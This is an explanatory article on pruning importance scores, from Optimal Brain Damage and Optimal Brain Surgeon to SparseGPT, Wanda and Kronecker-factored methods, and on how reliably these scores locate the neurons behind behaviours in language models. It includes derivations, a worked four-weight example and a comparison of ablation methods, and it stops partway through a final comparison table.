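# Finding important neurons in language models with pruning methods

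## Neurons, importance scores and pruning

Pruning removes parts of a trained neural network to make it smaller and reduce the computation needed to run it. To decide which parts to remove, a pruning method usually gives each one a number called an importance score. Engineers who want a smaller network look for the parts with the lowest scores. Researchers who study how language models work have become interested in the parts with the highest scores, because the parts a network needs most may also be those that do a particular job, such as reciting a licence text or making a verb agree with its subject.

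The networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It represents each token as a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block (usually called a "feed-forward layer"), which processes each token's vector separately. Each block adds its output to the vector, so the vector that leaves the last layer is the sum of the starting vector and every block's output.

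### The feed-forward layer as a sum over neurons

Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, as Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, point out. In its original form the layer has two matrices of weights. The first, W, multiplies the incoming vector x, and a simple non-linear function σ then acts on each component of the result:

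h = σ(Wx)

This is the hidden vector, and it is longer than x, four times longer in the model that they examined. The second matrix, V, turns h back into a vector of the original length. Multiplying a matrix by a vector amounts to adding up the matrix's columns, each weighted by one entry of the vector, so the output is

o = Vh = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

where vᵢ is the i-th column of V. A **neuron** is one component hᵢ together with the vector vᵢ that it multiplies. The number hᵢ, the neuron's activation, changes from token to token; vᵢ stays fixed once training ends. To remove neuron i is to drop the term hᵢvᵢ, and every other term in that layer's sum stays exactly as it was. Later layers do notice, since they read the altered total.

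Each term influences what the model writes to some extent separately from the others. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) found that many of the vectors vᵢ raise the probability of a recognisable group of related words, and that strengthening only ten of them in GPT-2 cut the toxicity of its output by almost half. But a neuron seldom acts alone. In the 2020 study, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer.

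Most recent models use a gated version of the layer, which Noam Shazeer proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). Each neuron has two input vectors instead of one, and its activation hᵢ is the product of two values, one computed from each vector. *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use this design. Gating changes only how the layer computes hᵢ. The output is still a sum of terms hᵢvᵢ, and removing a neuron still drops one term.

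It matters that a neuron is a component of h and not of the output o. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest sets of components that could account for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the sets drawn from h were about a hundred times smaller than those drawn from o. They hypothesize that this is because σ acts on each component of h separately, so training may favor giving single components their own roles, while the axes of o are arbitrary.

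The other common unit is the attention head. An attention block consists of several heads, each of which attends to earlier tokens in its own pattern. The block's output is the sum of the heads' outputs, so removing a head also removes one term from a sum. Heads are much fewer and much larger than neurons. One model of 1.5 billion parameters studied in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) has 336 heads and 250,880 neurons.

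### Loss, gradient and Hessian

The **loss** measures how badly a model predicts. For a language model, it is normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that actually came next, averaged over tokens. For a single token, the loss is 0 if that probability was 1, about 0.7 if it was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The loss can be computed over any text, from a whole library to the last word of a single sentence, and the choice matters a good deal.

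The **gradient** is a list with one slope per weight, which measures how fast the loss changes when that weight moves a little. The **Hessian** is a square table, with a row and a column for every weight, that records how those slopes change. Its diagonal entries give the curvature of the loss along one weight, and the others show how moving one weight changes the slope of another. Pruning needs the information in the Hessian because training tends to stop near the bottom of a valley in the loss, where all the slopes are close to zero and can't be used to tell the weights apart. If the valley is nearly flat in the direction of one weight and steep in the direction of another of equal size, deleting the first raises the loss much less than deleting the second. A model with seven billion weights has a Hessian with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so nobody writes it out in full.

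The gradient of the loss with respect to each neuron's activation gives a quick estimate of the effect of removing that neuron, for all neurons at once. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, object that this estimate is local. It describes the effect of a small change in activation, but removing a neuron is often a large change, and the loss is highly nonlinear.

### From compression to localisation

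Compression deletes the units with the lowest scores, often with further training to recover lost performance, and measures the loss on general text or a broad task. **Localisation** attributes a behaviour to a small set of units, chosen for their high scores. It usually keeps the weights frozen and measures the loss on that one behaviour.

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, made this switch for memorised text, passages that a model reproduces almost word for word when given their opening. They put a multiplier, called a gate, on every feed-forward neuron. They then trained only the gates, keeping the loss on one passage low while a penalty pushed as many gates as possible towards zero. The method selected the neurons whose gates stayed highest in each layer. The model's weights had to stay frozen because otherwise the surviving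 neurons might learn the passage afresh, and the result would show where a model can store the text rather than where this model stores it.

These importance scores fall into three families. Second-order saliency, the approach of Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the Hessian to estimate how much the loss would rise if a unit were removed. Related methods that need less compute use the size of the weights instead. Network slimming learns a scale for each unit under an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the scales' absolute values, and uses the learned scale as the score. Hard-concrete gates are random gates, one per unit, that are mostly either fully open or fully shut. They are trained under an L0 penalty, which penalizes the number of open gates, and a unit's score is how strongly its gate tends to stay open after training.

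A pruning score must meet a stricter standard when it is used to find important neurons than when it is used to compress a model. In compression, wrongly keeping a useless neuron wastes a little memory, and keeping only one of two interchangeable neurons, whichever it is, is not a mistake, but both are errors when the goal is to find where a behaviour comes from.

### Ablation

Importance scores are usually checked by **ablation**, which means removing the units at test time and observing the effect. **Zero ablation** sets their activations to zero, while **mean ablation** sets them to their average over a reference collection of text. Zero ablation is closer to pruning, since a deleted neuron contributes nothing, but the two kinds of ablation can give completely different results for the same neurons.

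Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B two-option questions about capital cities and picked out 12 neurons with large effects. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with their averages from other capital questions also did almost nothing. These activations had a typical size of 2.53 and typically differed from their average by only 0.12. The model relied on this nearly constant signal, which zeroing removed, but there was no sign that the signal carried information specific to a capital such as Paris. The two ablations gave different results because zeroing tests whether the network needs a neuron's output at all, while averaging tests whether it needs the variation in that output.

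Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement value can do damage. It deletes the information the unit carried about the input, and it may also mislead later layers, either because it resembles the signal for another input or because those layers never received such a value in training. To reduce the second effect, Li and Janson searched for the constant that did the least harm. For the median attention head or feed-forward block on a simple task in GPT-2 small, this constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage from zero ablation there therefore came from misleading later layers rather than from losing information. This result covers one small model and one task, with units much larger than a neuron, and the choice of replacement value does not always change the conclusion. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language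 Models* (2026) compared neurons selected for one domain with neurons selected for others in a model of 32 billion parameters. The domain's own neurons mattered more under zero ablation, mean ablation and replacement with activations from a contrasting input.

### Necessary and sufficient sets

A set of units is **necessary** for a behaviour if removing it breaks the behaviour, and **sufficient** if it still produces the behaviour when the other candidate units are removed. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes these as the usual tests for a set of parts that supposedly explains what a model does. The two tests can pick out different units.

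Suppose a model completes "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin" whenever its neurons supply at least one unit of push towards that word, and suppose neurons A and B each supply exactly one. Either neuron is sufficient for the answer, so neither is necessary. A method that removes neurons one at a time would give both a score of zero and miss the mechanism, although removing both destroys the answer. A penalty on the number of open gates instead favours keeping one neuron and shutting off the other, and which one survives may depend on chance in the training run.

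Arora and colleagues detect this with two measures. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that remains when only the chosen set is left intact, and completeness is the share that remains when only the chosen set is removed. The name "completeness" is confusing because a good set scores near 0 on it, but near 1 on faithfulness. In the Dublin example, A alone has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1, which shows that something else can produce the behaviour without it. A and B together have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

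If each neuron supplies half a unit, both are necessary, neither is sufficient, and each looks fully responsible when removed by itself. Yavuz found something similar in real models. He asked questions such as who killed the father of the Lion King's main character, then overwrote 12 neurons with their activations from the simpler question of who the main character is. This usually switched the answer to that of the simpler question, here from Scar to Simba. He then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Among the questions where the full group switched the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch it in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for a second and 7 of 8 for a third. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's initial preference for the right answer was weak, and in 4 of the 13 where the preference was strong. Yavuz chose the line between weak and strong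 after seeing some of the data, and the models are small, but the pattern makes sense. How necessary a set looks depends partly on how close the model already was to giving another answer.

### What a score depends on

A high importance score doesn't show that a neuron is specific to the behaviour being tested, because a neuron that supports all of a model's output will rank high for any behaviour. In Yavuz's ten capital-city questions, the same neuron came out strongest every time. For this reason, after removing the neurons they found for one memorised passage, Chang and colleagues also checked how well the model still recited the others.

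The choice of tokens can matter just as much. Mishra scored attention heads in models that write out their reasoning before answering arithmetic word problems. By the time such a model gives its final answer, it has usually stated that answer in its reasoning and only needs to copy it. The loss on the final answer is therefore almost zero, and removing most heads barely changes it. When heads were scored by this loss, a single head in one model received 97% of the total score, and the ranking of the rest was close to arbitrary. Pruning by the final-answer loss left two models with 1.5 billion parameters 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points less accurate than pruning by the loss on the reasoning. The results for two larger models were too noisy to show whether the same is true of them.

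In the same study, the median effect of removing one neuron was about a quarter of the smallest change that Mishra could distinguish from rounding error, whereas the effects of removing single heads were large enough to measure. A ranking of 250,880 neurons may therefore be mostly noise, even if it looks more precise than a ranking of 336 heads.

A unit's score also depends on how other units respond to its removal. Even with every weight frozen, later activations change. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four models judge statements true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each carried about half of the effect. They then weakened the signal from those neurons and tracked 81 later units, chosen because their weights favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsity. Of these, 52 opposed the signal in the intact model and did so less as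 it weakened. On this account, the network's apparent self-repair occurs because units that already opposed the signal have less to oppose. Whether or not this is true repair, the measured damage is smaller than the removed neuron's contribution. Training gates together accounts for some of this, since each gate's value is learned alongside the others. Optimal Brain Surgeon also lets the remaining weights change, so a weight's score is the damage left after the others have compensated for its removal as well as they can.

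## How Optimal Brain Surgeon scores a weight

Optimal Brain Surgeon extends Optimal Brain Damage, an earlier method that estimates how much deleting a weight would increase the training error if the other weights stayed fixed.

### Optimal Brain Damage

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, defined the saliency of a weight as the change in the loss caused by deleting, or ablating, that weight. Measuring this directly means deleting each weight in turn and rerunning the network on the training data, which they considered far too laborious even for a network with 2,578 weights. They instead estimated it from the slopes and curvatures of the loss.

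If each weight wᵢ changes by a small amount δwᵢ, a Taylor expansion gives the change in the loss as

δL = Σᵢ gᵢδwᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Hᵢᵢδwᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Hᵢⱼδwᵢδwⱼ + higher-order terms

where gᵢ is the slope along weight i and the Hᵢⱼ are the entries of the Hessian. Le Cun and colleagues kept only the sum with Hᵢᵢ in it. The slopes are zero if training has reached a minimum, and the higher-order terms are small if the loss is close to quadratic. They dropped the cross terms, those with Hᵢⱼ, mainly because the full Hessian of their network had about 6.5 million entries and was very hard to compute. Deleting weight i means setting δwᵢ = −wᵢ, which leaves

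saliency = ½ Hᵢᵢwᵢ²

A weight scores high if it is large and the loss curves steeply along it. A backward pass through the network yields the diagonal entries Hᵢᵢ with about as much computation as a gradient takes.

The experiments used a network that read handwritten and printed digits. Deleting weights in order of saliency raised the loss much less than deleting them in order of size, and random deletion raised it too much to plot on the same graph. For roughly the first 800 deletions, about 30% of the weights, the total saliency of the deleted weights was close to the actual rise in the loss. After that, the total was too low. Cross terms matter more as more weights are deleted, and deleting larger weights takes the loss outside the region where it is roughly quadratic. With retraining, the network could lose 60% of its weights and perform almost as well as before.

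Le Cun and colleagues also used the saliencies to study how a network was built. In an older digit network with 10,000 weights, they were surprised to find that several large groups of weights were expendable, and they removed the entire second-to-last layer. The squared error on the training set grew tenfold, yet the network misclassified fewer test digits than before. The saliencies estimated effects on the squared error, which was a poor guide to what the network needed to classify digits.

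### Letting the other weights adjust

After Optimal Brain Damage deletes a weight, retraining has to repair the harm. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, built the repair into the score. Among all the changes to the weights that bring wᵢ to zero, they looked for the one that raises the loss least:

minimise ½ δwᵀHδw, subject to eᵢᵀδw + wᵢ = 0

The expression ½ δwᵀHδw combines the two sums of second-order terms above, with the cross terms now included. The vector eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so the constraint sets δwᵢ = −wᵢ and leaves every other weight free to change.

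The standard way to solve such a problem is to add the constraint to the objective with an unknown multiplier λ:

½ δwᵀHδw + λ(eᵢᵀδw + wᵢ)

Setting the derivative with respect to δw to zero gives Hδw + λeᵢ = 0, and so δw = −λH⁻¹eᵢ. Substituting this into the constraint gives λ = wᵢ/[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ, where [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the inverse Hessian. The best change to the weights is therefore

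δw = −(wᵢ/[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ) H⁻¹eᵢ

and the rise in the loss that remains after this change is

saliency = wᵢ²/(2[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ)

The vector H⁻¹eᵢ is the i-th column of the inverse Hessian, and its other entries determine how much each remaining weight changes. The full procedure trains a network to a minimum, deletes the weight with the lowest saliency, updates all the others, recomputes the inverse, and repeats until every remaining deletion would increase the error substantially.

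Optimal Brain Surgeon's saliency has the same form as Optimal Brain Damage's, but with 1/[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ in place of Hᵢᵢ. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026), which applies the same reasoning to another kind of unit, derives a version that shows how the two terms are related. The term 1/[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ equals Hᵢᵢ minus the part of the curvature that the other weights can cancel by moving. At a minimum of the loss, that part is never negative, so a weight's Optimal Brain Surgeon score is never higher than its Optimal Brain Damage score.

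If the Hessian is diagonal, adjusting the other weights cannot offset the removal of one, and the formula reduces to Optimal Brain Damage. If the Hessian is also proportional to the identity matrix, every Hᵢᵢ is the same number c and the saliency is ½cwᵢ², which ranks weights by size alone. Magnitude pruning therefore assumes that the loss curves equally along every weight and that no two weights interact. Hassibi and Stork found this assumption false in every problem they examined, with many cross terms as large as the diagonal ones. Dropping the cross terms can be worse than ignoring curvature altogether. In *WoodFisher*, Singh and Alistarh (2020) pruned an image classifier with about 300,000 weights. After they removed more than 30% of the weights, scores from a diagonal approximation did worse than magnitude, while scores that kept the cross terms within each layer did better than both.

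### A worked example

An example network has four weights, w = (1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 0.5). Its Hessian has 4, 4, 1 and 10 on the diagonal, 3.6 in the two entries that link weights 1 and 2, and zeros elsewhere.

| Weight | Value | Curvature Hᵢᵢ | Optimal Brain Damage saliency | Optimal Brain Surgeon saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 2.00 | **0.38** |
| 2 | 1.1 | 4 | 2.42 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1 | **0.72** | 0.72 |
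| 4 | 0.5 | 10 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Magnitude pruning deletes weight 4 because it is the smallest. Optimal Brain Damage deletes weight 3, even though it is the largest, because the loss curves little along it. Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes weight 1. For weights 1 and 2, the diagonal entries of the inverse Hessian are 4/(4² − 3.6²) = 1.316, so weight 1 scores 1.0²/(2 × 1.316) = 0.38.

We can work out the update without the inverse. Lowering weight 1 from 1.0 to 0 gives the loss a slope of −3.6 along weight 2, so raising weight 2 reduces the loss. The slope increases by 4 for each unit added to weight 2, so it reaches zero when weight 2 has risen by 3.6/4 = 0.9, from 1.1 to 2.0. After both changes, the loss has risen by 0.38. If weight 2 had stayed at 1.1, deleting weight 1 would have raised the loss by 2.0, more than five times as much.

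A cross term this large would arise if weights 1 and 2 were applied to two inputs that nearly always rise and fall together. For a single linear unit trained on squared error, with inputs that average zero, a cross term of 3.6 and diagonal entries of 4 correspond to a correlation of 0.9 between the inputs. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) interprets the update in the same way, with the surviving inputs taking over the drive that a correlated, deleted input used to supply.

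### Removal with and without compensation

In the example, weights 1 and 2 have the highest saliencies when the other weights are held fixed and the lowest when the others can adjust. Hassibi and Stork say that Optimal Brain Damage often deletes the wrong weights. That criticism is fair for compression, where the aim is a good small network and it doesn't matter if the surviving weights change.

For interpretation, it is less clear which score is wrong. Each cross term multiplies the changes in two different weights, so all of them are zero when only one weight changes. On a quadratic loss, ½Hᵢᵢwᵢ² is then the exact increase in loss from ablating one weight, and the diagonal approximation can introduce error only when several weights are ablated at once. For a researcher asking what the network relies on as it stands, the relevant score for weight 1 is 2.0. The score of 0.38 is the smallest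 increase in loss possible when the weight is removed and the other weights are adjusted to compensate.

A low Optimal Brain Surgeon score can therefore mean that a weight does nothing, or that it does a lot but the other weights could be adjusted to compensate. Comparing the score with the one for plain removal distinguishes these cases, because an unused weight scores low on both, while weight 1 scores high under plain removal and low under compensated removal. A high Optimal Brain Surgeon score is stronger evidence of importance than a large ablation effect, since it implies that no adjustment of the other weights would make up for the removal, if the quadratic approximation holds.

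Li and Janson define a component's importance by the best performance the model could have achieved without it. This is close to the compensated view, but they require every other part of the model to stay fixed, because the purpose is to interpret that model. Their definition therefore doesn't allow weight 2 to increase from 1.1 to 2.0.

A network can partly compensate for a disabled component even when its weights are frozen. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this self-repair after replacing the outputs of single attention heads with their outputs on other text, and the amount varied from head to head. Optimal Brain Surgeon also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removed one, which the original network never does.

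Replaceable weights also cause problems when several are removed together. After weight 1 is deleted and weight 2 has risen to 2.0, weight 1 can no longer compensate for removing weight 2, so deleting weight 2 raises the loss by another ½ × 4 × 2.0² = 8.0. The total increase is 8.38, about ten times the sum of the two original scores, 0.84. Optimal Brain Surgeon therefore recomputes every score after each deletion. Singh and Alistarh show that two weights can be treated separately only if the entry of H⁻¹ that links them is zero. Finding the best set of many weights to remove is intractable, so they rank weights by their separate scores and add up the updates.

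A neuron's output vector has hundreds or thousands of weights, so the score for a whole neuron has to deal with this. *S³* (2026) gives the formula for a block of weights. If b is the vector of weights in the block and M is the part of H⁻¹ that belongs to them, then

saliency of the block = ½ bᵀM⁻¹b

Treating weights 1 and 2 as one block gives 8.38 directly. So a neuron can be hard to replace even if each of its weights is easy to replace, and adding up the weights' scores would not show this.

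### Computing the inverse Hessian

Inverting a matrix with n rows and columns directly takes on the order of n³ operations. Hassibi and Stork found a cheaper route by approximating the Hessian. For a network with one output, let xₖ be the gradient of that output with respect to all n weights on training example k. Then, for P examples,

H ≈ (1/P) Σₖ xₖxₖᵀ

The outer product xₖxₖᵀ is a table of the products of every pair of entries in xₖ. Two weights get a large cross term if the output responds to both on the same examples, either mostly in the same direction or mostly in opposite directions. The approximation leaves out a term proportional to the network's remaining error on each example, which is small after successful training.

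The advantage of this form is that a standard identity updates the inverse each time the sum gains an outer product. The calculation starts from H₀ = αI, where I is the identity matrix and α is a small constant between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, and then takes the examples one by one:

Hₖ⁻¹ = Hₖ₋₁⁻¹ − (Hₖ₋₁⁻¹xₖxₖᵀHₖ₋₁⁻¹)/(P + xₖᵀHₖ₋₁⁻¹xₖ)

Computing the full inverse takes one pass through the data and on the order of Pn² operations. The constant α guarantees that the inverse exists and also penalizes large changes to the weights. The computation is repeated for every deletion, and storing the matrix takes about n²/2 numbers, or 15 million for a network of 5,546 weights. Methods for large models, such as *The LLM Surgeon* (2023), keep the two formulas but replace the Hessian with approximations that are easier to compute and store.

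The number of examples becomes a serious problem when the loss covers only one behaviour. Suppose a researcher builds the matrix from the loss gradients on a memorised passage of 50 tokens. The 50 outer products supply curvature in at most 50 directions, and in every other direction the only curvature is α. In a network with millions of weights, the researcher can then set nearly any weight to zero and adjust the others to keep the loss on those 50 tokens almost unchanged. Nearly all the scores come out close to ½αwᵢ², which ranks weights by magnitude, so the scores are almost no help in working out how the model produces the passage.

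### A minimum and a small change

Both methods assume that the network sits at a minimum of the loss and that a deletion is a small step. In *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020), Laurent, Ballas and colleagues tested these assumptions on three small image classifiers. They compared Optimal Brain Damage with a score that also includes the slope, |−gᵢwᵢ + ½Hᵢᵢwᵢ²|, and deleted more than 95% of the weights in up to 140 rounds. They did not retrain between rounds, so the networks moved away from their minimum as pruning went on. They also tried several strengths of a penalty on large steps. At the best strength for each score, the loss of a residual network changed by 2.23 with magnitude pruning, 1.95 with Optimal Brain Damage and 1.22 with the slope included. The slope alone, |gᵢwᵢ|, did almost as well at 1.36.

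Step size mattered too. Spreading the deletions over many rounds drastically reduced the damage, while Optimal Brain Damage diverged in all five runs when it used a single round and no penalty on large steps. The quadratic approximation can still be accurate for fairly large changes. Singh and Alistarh pruned each of three layers of a trained image classifier to half its weights and found that the predicted loss followed the true loss closely.

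Laurent and colleagues also fine-tuned their pruned networks. In the two larger networks, how well pruning preserved the loss correlated only weakly with the error after fine-tuning (rank correlations of 0.27 and 0.20). Low error after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the pruning scores estimated the damage correctly.

When the loss covers a single behaviour, the assumption of a minimum needs separate justification, because training flattens the average slope over the whole training corpus and the slope on one sentence may still be steep. On a passage that the model recites with near certainty, the slopes are close to zero, but so is the curvature, because small changes to the weights barely move probabilities that are already close to 1. The formula then assigns low saliencies to all the weights, including any whose removal would destroy the recitation.

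### The early experiments

Hassibi and Stork began with exclusive-or (XOR), the function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They trained a network with nine weights until it made no errors, then used magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon to choose one weight each to delete. Each method chose a different weight. After Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted its weight and updated the others, the network still made no errors, without retraining. When either of the other two weights was deleted instead, further training could not bring the error back to zero. On other trained networks, the two older methods sometimes chose a correct weight, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time.

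The MONK's problems are three small benchmark tasks in which a network classifies objects described by a few attributes. Optimal Brain Surgeon pruned the networks that had done best on these tasks in a large comparison of learning methods, and whose training had already penalised large weights. It cut them from 58 weights to 14, from 39 to 15 and from 39 to 4, with the same accuracy on training and test data.

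A larger test used NETtalk, a task in which a network learns to pronounce written English. Hassibi and Stork started with 5,546 weights, pruned to 2,438, retrained, and pruned again to 1,560. The test error fell from 5,259 to 4,701. Because they retrained between the two rounds of pruning, this improvement can't be attributed entirely to the update formula.

The XOR experiment was the only one of these that included retraining after pruning with Optimal Brain Damage, and its network had just nine weights. Hassibi, Stork and colleagues (1993), in *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, compared the two methods on larger networks and retrained after every Optimal Brain Damage deletion. On an artificial classification task with a 64-weight network, the test error under Optimal Brain Surgeon fell until 22 weights had been deleted, while under Optimal Brain Damage it tended to rise. They suggest that retraining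 made the network fit noise in the training data again. Optimal Brain Surgeon also began to perform badly after about 24 deletions, possibly because the quadratic approximation was no longer accurate. In a network that controlled a photocopier's voltage, pruning from 65 weights to 34 left a test error of 0.012 with Optimal Brain Surgeon and 0.023 with Optimal Brain Damage.

The same study tried to save computation by keeping only five directions of the inverse Hessian. The networks for the MONK's problems then needed 28, 27 and 11 weights, compared with 14, 16 and 4 with the full method. Discarding most of the information about how weights interact made the choice of weights much worse, and other versions of the score that use less computation could have the same problem.

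Hassibi and Stork also argued that their pruned networks were simple enough for someone to recover the logical rules behind the MONK's data, and that pruning might therefore help with the complaint that neural networks are unintelligible. They pointed to an existing technique for extracting such rules but did not report extracting any themselves. A network with four weights is easier to read than one with 39, but each deletion also changed the remaining weights, so the original network may have solved the task differently from the pruned one.

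## Second-order and magnitude scores in language models

The networks in the early pruning experiments had about ten thousand weights at most. The Hessian of a model with seven billion weights would take up about a hundred million terabytes at two bytes per entry. Inverting it directly would take about 3 × 10²⁹ operations, which would keep a processor that does 10¹⁵ operations a second busy for about eleven million years. Even a single matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, a common size in such a model, has a Hessian with 281 trillion entries. Second-order methods for language models therefore discard nearly all of the Hessian, and the choice of what to discard affects what the score measures.

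### Blocks of the empirical Fisher matrix

The **Fisher matrix** is the usual substitute for the Hessian of a next-token loss. It is the average outer product of the loss gradient with itself, over next tokens sampled from the model's predictions. If those predictions match the true frequencies in the data, the Fisher matrix equals the expected Hessian. The **empirical Fisher matrix** instead uses the actual next tokens in the data, so it can be computed from the gradients that ordinary backward passes produce.

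In *The Optimal BERT Surgeon*, Kurtic, Campos and colleagues (2022) applied this to BERT, an early language model with 85 million weights in its transformer layers. They cut the matrix into blocks of 50 weights and kept only the cross terms inside each block. This reduced the inverse from 7 × 10¹⁵ entries to about four billion, few enough to fit on one graphics card. They then computed each block's inverse from 1,024 gradients, one outer product at a time, as Hassibi and Stork had done for a whole network.

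Keeping more cross terms might not have helped. The 1,024 gradients are plenty for a block of 50 weights, but across all 85 million weights they supply curvature in at most 1,024 directions. Kurtic and colleagues found that a competing method without blocks needed many more gradients to be accurate, and it pruned worse in their tests. With blocks, however, only the other 49 weights in a block can compensate for a deleted one. A weight's score therefore lies between its Optimal Brain Damage score and its full Optimal Brain Surgeon score.

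In one test, researchers deleted two of every four consecutive weights in a BERT model trained to answer questions about a passage, without retraining it. Its F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answers, fell from 88.5 to 50.0 with magnitude pruning and to 83.2 with the second-order method. The second-order method also updated the remaining weights, so the difference doesn't come only from which weights were deleted.

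### A separate loss for each layer

A cheaper approach changes the loss instead of approximating its Hessian. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, prune each weight matrix so that its output changes as little as possible on some sample text, called calibration data. If the columns of X are the inputs that the matrix W receives for each token, and Ŵ is the pruned matrix, the loss is the squared error

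‖WX − ŴX‖²

Each row of W produces one component of the output, so the rows can be treated separately. Changing a row by δw raises the error by δwᵀXXᵀδw. Setting this equal to the usual form ½ δwᵀHδw gives H = 2XXᵀ. *OBS-Diff* (2025), which applies the method to image generators, gives the same formula. Frantar and Alistarh omit the factor of 2, which doesn't affect the ranking.

Both assumptions of Optimal Brain Surgeon now hold exactly, because the loss is quadratic and the original weights are at its minimum, where the error is zero. The Hessian is also small, with 4,096 × 4,096 entries for a weight matrix with 4,096 inputs, and every row of the weight matrix starts with the same Hessian.

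Once different rows have lost different weights, each row needs its own inverse. SparseGPT avoids this by going through the columns from left to right and adjusting only the weights further to the right, so all rows can share one sequence of inverses. Pruning a model with 175 billion weights this way took under 4.5 hours. At that size, accuracy held under magnitude pruning only until about 10% of the weights were removed and collapsed beyond 30%, while SparseGPT removed 50–60% with little loss.

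The shortcut makes SparseGPT's scores hard to interpret because a weight's score depends partly on its position. A weight near the right-hand edge has few others left to compensate for it, and earlier deletions have already changed its value. *ROSE* (2026) replaces the fixed order with another to improve accuracy.

A more basic problem for localisation is that the layer-wise loss measures how much a layer's output changes, whether or not later layers use that output. *The LLM Surgeon* criticises SparseGPT for leaving out the gradients that connect a layer's output to the model's predictions. A weight can therefore score high without affecting the behaviour of interest.

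### Wanda

The most widely used simplification is Wanda, short for "pruning by weights and activations", which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*. It follows from the layer-wise loss in three steps. For the weight wᵢⱼ that connects input j to output i, the Optimal Brain Surgeon saliency is

wᵢⱼ²/(2[H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ), with H = 2XXᵀ

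The j-th diagonal entry of XXᵀ is ‖Xⱼ‖², the sum over tokens of the squared values of input j. Dropping the cross terms makes [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ equal to 1/(2‖Xⱼ‖²), and the saliency becomes

wᵢⱼ²‖Xⱼ‖²

Taking the square root leaves the ranking unchanged and gives Wanda's score:

|wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

The square of the Wanda score is exactly how much the layer's squared error rises when one weight is deleted and nothing else changes. Wanda is therefore Optimal Brain Damage applied to the layer-wise loss, and Sun and colleagues describe it as a renaissance of the older method.

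The input norm matters in large language models because a few components of their hidden vectors are about 100 times larger than the rest. A weight of 0.02 on one of these components contributes more to the output than a weight of 1 on an ordinary one, but magnitude pruning deletes the smaller weight first.

Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA models and averaged accuracy over seven tasks. The 7-billion-weight model fell from 60.0% to 46.9% with magnitude pruning, 54.9% with SparseGPT and 54.2% with Wanda. The 65-billion-weight model fell from 67.0% to 62.7%, 66.3% and 66.7%, respectively. Wanda matched SparseGPT in the larger model without adjusting the remaining weights to compensate for deletions, and its scores took as little as 1/300 of the time to compute.

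Wanda compares weights only with others that feed the same output, and it removes the same fraction from each group. In language models, this worked better than ranking all the weights in a layer together, though it did not in image classifiers. In the first matrix of a feed-forward layer, each output is a neuron, so every neuron loses the same fraction of its input weights. Wanda can therefore preserve a model very well without determining whether one neuron matters more than another.

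### Kronecker factors

*The LLM Surgeon* keeps the model's own loss and still avoids storing a full Hessian. On a single token, the gradient for the weight in row r and column c of a matrix is g_r a_c, where a_c is the input to that weight and g_r is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output it feeds. The Fisher entry for two weights is therefore an average of four factors, g_r g_s a_c a_d. The method replaces this average with a product of two averages:

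mean(g_r g_s a_c a_d) ≈ mean(g_r g_s) · mean(a_c a_d)

The averages on the right form two small matrices, G for the output gradients and A for the inputs. The whole Fisher block is approximated by their Kronecker product, G ⊗ A, which multiplies every entry of G by every entry of A. Its inverse is G⁻¹ ⊗ A⁻¹. *EigenDamage* (2019) had used the same approximation to prune image networks. Up to a constant, SparseGPT corresponds to the special case where G is the identity matrix, which weights every output equally.

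The approximation assumes that inputs and gradients vary independently, which is least plausible for specialised neurons. Suppose an input a and a gradient g are both 1 on the same 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest. The mean of g²a² is 0.01, but the product of the means of g² and a² is 0.0001, so the estimated curvature is a hundred times too small.

For one matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, the methods compare as follows.

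| Source | Loss | Interactions kept | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurtic and colleagues | The model's loss | Within blocks of 50 weights | 839 million |
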